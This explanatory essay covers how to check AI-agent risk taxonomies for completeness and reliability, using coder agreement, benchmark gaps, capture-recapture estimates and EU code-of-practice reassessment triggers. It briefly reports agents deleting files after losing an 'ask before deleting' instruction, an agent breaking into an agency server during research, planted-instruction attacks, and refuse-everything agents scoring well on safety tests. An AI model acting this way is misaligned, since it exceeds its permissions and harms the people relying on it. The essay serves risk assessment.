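La Malfa and colleagues extended the taxonomy until it covered all their scenarios, so the full coverage they report is not evidence that it is complete. The 222 real incidents did reveal a gap. They were the only source of the category "Geopolitical and security risks", which fit none of the 8,356 generated scenarios. The prompt had asked about one job task at a time, which probably steered the model away from international conflict, so another 8,000 scenarios from the same prompt would probably not have revealed the gap.

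More than a fifth of the generated scenarios (1,782) concerned workers who gradually lose their skills or stop checking what the agent produces. Incident databases capture these problems poorly because they contain only harms that somebody noticed and publicly reported, and a slow loss of skill may never produce an event to report.

To illustrate how large this bias can be with invented figures, suppose over-reliance on agents harms 10,000 people a year and one case in 10,000 reaches a database, while agents that delete files harm 20 people a year and half of those cases reach it. The database will gain about one report of over-reliance and ten of deleted files each year, although over-reliance is 500 times as common. There is about a 37% chance that a given year will have no reports of over-reliance, and a taxonomy based on that year's incidents would omit the more common harm. Counts of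 generated scenarios are no better as estimates of frequency, because they depend on the prompt and the model.

A fair sorting test has to use cases that played no part in building the taxonomy. La Malfa and colleagues recruited 26 workers and gave each five such cases, a mix of generated scenarios and real incidents. The workers sorted each case once under the new taxonomy, once under the generative AI taxonomy it extended, and once under the MIT domains. They could also answer "no good fit".

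| Taxonomy | Cases with a place | Cases with no good fit, out of 130 |
|---|---|---|
| Workplace agents | 97.7% | 3 |
| Generative AI | 96.2% | 5 |
| MIT domains | 96.9% | 4 |

A difference of one or two cases in 130 is no evidence that any of the three schemes is more complete. When the workers used the MIT scheme, 52% of their answers fell into a single domain, "AI system safety, failures, and limitations". The MIT scheme had a place for nearly everything partly because this domain is so broad that it makes the scheme almost complete by definition.

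A taxonomy's builder can reduce the number of cases that fit no category by making one category vaguer, but that category will then take in many more cases. The builder should therefore report the share of cases in the largest category alongside the share that fit no category.

If a taxonomy's builder sorts 200 new incidents and every one fits a category, the true share of similar incidents that fit none could still be as high as 1.5%, at 95% confidence. This limit applies only to the kinds of incident that reach the database.

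### Whether two coders agree

A taxonomy with a category for every case is still of little use if two people put the same case in different categories. To check for this, the builder gives two coders the same cases and written definitions and has them classify the cases independently.

The percentage of cases on which they agree can mislead. Suppose each coder puts 90% of cases under "system failure" and 10% under "misuse". If they chose at random in those proportions, they would still agree on

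0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%

of the cases. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. It is the agreement beyond chance, as a share of the most that was possible:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If the coders agreed on 88% of the cases, kappa would be (0.88 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.33, which is poor. With five equally common categories, chance agreement is 20%, so a taxonomy whose coders agreed on 76% of the cases would have a kappa of 0.70 and would be the better taxonomy despite the lower percentage.

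One result in the workplace study has the same problem. La Malfa and colleagues had two AI models rate the plausibility of 370 scenarios from 1 to 5. The models rarely gave the same score, but they agreed 98.9% of the time once the researchers merged the scores into positive, neutral and negative. One model's scores averaged 4.81 across the full set of scenarios, so nearly everything must have counted as positive. Two judges could agree every time without reading the scenarios, by calling them all plausible.

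High agreement is also easy to get if the second coder sees the first coder's answers. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) records which of ten risks each of 45 published tests and related resources covers. One researcher made the 450 decisions, then three AI models checked them for mistakes and suggested no change to 99.1%. Li and colleagues say that this is not independent coding and that the figure probably overstates reliability, because the models started from the existing answers.

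Both examples measure agreement between AI models, or between models and one person. Anyone building a taxonomy for human assessors needs to test it with human coders who start from blank sheets.

Published comparisons of taxonomies would also benefit from a second coder. La Malfa and colleagues describe the MIT repository as built specifically for agentic systems, while Galdon Clavell and colleagues report that it has no match for their category on agents. Both descriptions look wrong, since the repository covers AI in general and has a subdomain on interacting agents.

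The cases the coders disagree on are the most useful result of the exercise. If one coder files the Medicare breach under cyberattacks and the other under misalignment, the two categories probably belong on separate axes. If several disputed cases share a feature that no category covers, the taxonomy may be missing a category. Coders also need the option to answer "none of these". Without it, each will put a case that doesn't fit into whichever category seems closest, and the gap will look like an ordinary disagreement.

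### Comparison with the available tests

Published safety tests are another source of entries, because researchers have to decide exactly what could go wrong before they can design a test for it. If a test measures a danger that the taxonomy doesn't include, the builder should consider adding it. An entry that no test measures should stay, but the assessor needs to know that there is little evidence about it.

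Li and colleagues found 40 tests of agents' behaviour from April 2023 to March 2026. Nine mainly concern groups of agents and seven concern an agent's memory. None has robustness as its main subject, though seven address it as a secondary topic. Robustness failures here include acting on invented facts, letting one early mistake spoil a long plan, and behaving safely in one situation but not in an equivalent one. This gap is serious because general models often answer a question correctly and then fail a close variant of it.

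The number of tests can exaggerate how well researchers have studied a risk. All nine tests of groups of agents use isolated environments and give the agents a limited set of tools. Only five of the 40 tests in the collection run agents in live settings or in containers, which are sealed-off environments where agents can use real tools. Twenty-four measure safety but not whether the agent does any useful work, so an agent that refused every request could get an excellent score.

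A good result on one test is also weak evidence of a good result on another. Li and colleagues ran twelve models on four of the tests and compared the rankings. Agreement was 0.10 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings), no more than chance would produce. Some disagreement was likely because the four tests cover different dangers, including harmful requests from users and instructions planted in documents. But with agreement this low, an assessor can't use a model's refusal of harmful requests as evidence that it will resist a planted instruction.

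Some known hazards have no test. An agent can process only a limited amount of text at once, so on a long job its software replaces older text with a summary. If the summary leaves out the instruction "ask me before deleting anything", the agent may start deleting files. Li and colleagues cite real incidents like this but found no test for the hazard. A taxonomy based only on published tests would omit it, although it can occur without an attacker and could affect any agent on a long enough job.

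Laws and standards have a similar gap. Galdon Clavell and colleagues compared their category on agents with 18 frameworks, including laws, technical standards and research taxonomies. They found a close match in five frameworks, a weak match in the EU AI Act and one other, and no match in the remaining eleven. A company that checks its taxonomy only against the law could therefore cover every legal category and still have almost nothing about agents.

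### Estimating what both teams missed

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back and counting the marked fish in a second catch. Software engineers have used this method, called *capture-recapture*, for inspections in which several reviewers look for defects in the same code. It can also be applied to hazards.

Suppose two teams study the hospital's agent separately. One lists 40 hazards and the other 35, with 20 on both lists. The second team found 20 of the first team's 40, which is half. If it was equally good at finding all the other hazards, its 35 are half of the total, so the estimate is

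40 × 35 ÷ 20 = 70

Together the teams listed 40 + 35 − 20 = 55 different hazards, which leaves an estimated 15 that neither found.

Because the lists are so short, chance has a large effect on the estimate. A standard formula gives a 95% range of about 56 to 83 hazards in total, so between 1 and 28 could still be missing. The result also depends on what counts as the same hazard, since one team might write "privacy breach" where the other writes "sends a file to the wrong person". If a stricter judge accepts only 14 matches instead of 20, the estimated total rises to 100.

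The more serious problem is that the two teams may have the same blind spots. Suppose both teams are made up of software engineers, and the agent has 30 further hazards that only a nurse would recognise. The teams' lists and the estimate of 70 would stay the same, but the true total would be 100, with 45 hazards missing instead of 15.

The estimate is too low even if the blind spots are only partial. Suppose there are 50 obvious hazards, of which each team finds 70%, and 50 obscure ones, of which each finds 10%. Each team then lists 35 + 5 = 40. If they search independently, the expected overlap is

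50 × 0.7 × 0.7 + 50 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 25

and the estimate is 40 × 40 ÷ 25 = 64. It suggests that 9 hazards are missing when the real number is 45. The obvious hazards make up nearly all of the overlap, so the teams seem more thorough than they are.

The estimate can also be too high, for example when a team of nurses and a team of security engineers find few of the same hazards because they look in different places. Overestimating is the safer mistake, and two such teams will probably find more hazards between them than two similar ones.

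Using two AI models as the two teams would be cheap, but models from different companies often fail on the same questions, so their lists may well omit the same hazards. Thousands of scenarios generated by one model from one prompt, as in the workplace study, should count as a single team's list.

Capture-recapture also assumes that the total stays fixed while the teams work. That is roughly true of X-ray software, but for a general-purpose agent it holds only for one version with a fixed set of tools and uses. A new tool makes the old estimate obsolete. A high estimate is a good reason to keep looking, but the method is a poor basis for deciding to stop when the estimate is low.

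### Keeping the list open

Koessler and Schuett warn that companies can rarely make a taxonomy fully comprehensive and should therefore not rely on just one. They recommend at least two complementary classifications of catastrophic risks, several for each source of risk, and regular reviews, for example every three or six months. They also point out that checklists, which companies often base on taxonomies, tend to miss dangers that nobody anticipated. Open questions such as "what else could this agent do with access to email?" help, but answering them takes more expertise than ticking boxes.

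A review every six months isn't enough for software that can gain a new tool the day after a review. The European Commission's code of practice combines an open-ended search for risks with events that require a new search.

Measure 2.1 requires a company to look for risks beyond the four that the code specifies, using sources such as research, incidents and near misses, and what it has learned from its own and similar models since their release. Measure 3.2 adds open-ended testing, in which testers look for unexpected behaviour as well as known dangers.

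The company must also state in advance which foreseeable conditions would invalidate its case that the risks are acceptable. Measure 7.6 requires it to update its report to the EU's AI Office if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has seriously undermined that case. The examples include:

- one of the conditions it named has occurred
- the model's capabilities, propensities or affordances have changed materially, for instance through more training or new tools
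- people are using the model, or building it into products, in materially different ways
- the model or a similar one has been involved in a serious incident or near miss
- new evidence suggests that the earlier tests or assessment were materially inaccurate

Measure 1.2 also requires a full new risk assessment on such grounds, starting with the search for risks. If the company is deliberately changing the model, it has to finish the assessment before releasing the change. For its most capable models, it also has to update the report at least every six months, with exceptions such as when nothing relevant about the model has changed.

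The rules have two weak points. The company is the first to decide whether a change is material, and it can reuse any part of an earlier assessment that is still appropriate. Reusing the results of an expensive laboratory test makes sense, but a company could also reuse its old list of risks without searching again. An outside reviewer should therefore ask what the company did to look for new risks, even if it found none.

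Organisations that the code doesn't bind, such as the hospital, could adopt the same triggers. The trigger for incidents involving similar models is especially valuable because it lets one organisation learn from another's accident. After the Medicare breach, for example, any developer with a comparable research agent would have had reason to check whether its list included break-ins during ordinary research. But other developers can do this only once they hear about the incident, and OpenAI was slow to tell even the agency whose server its agent had entered.
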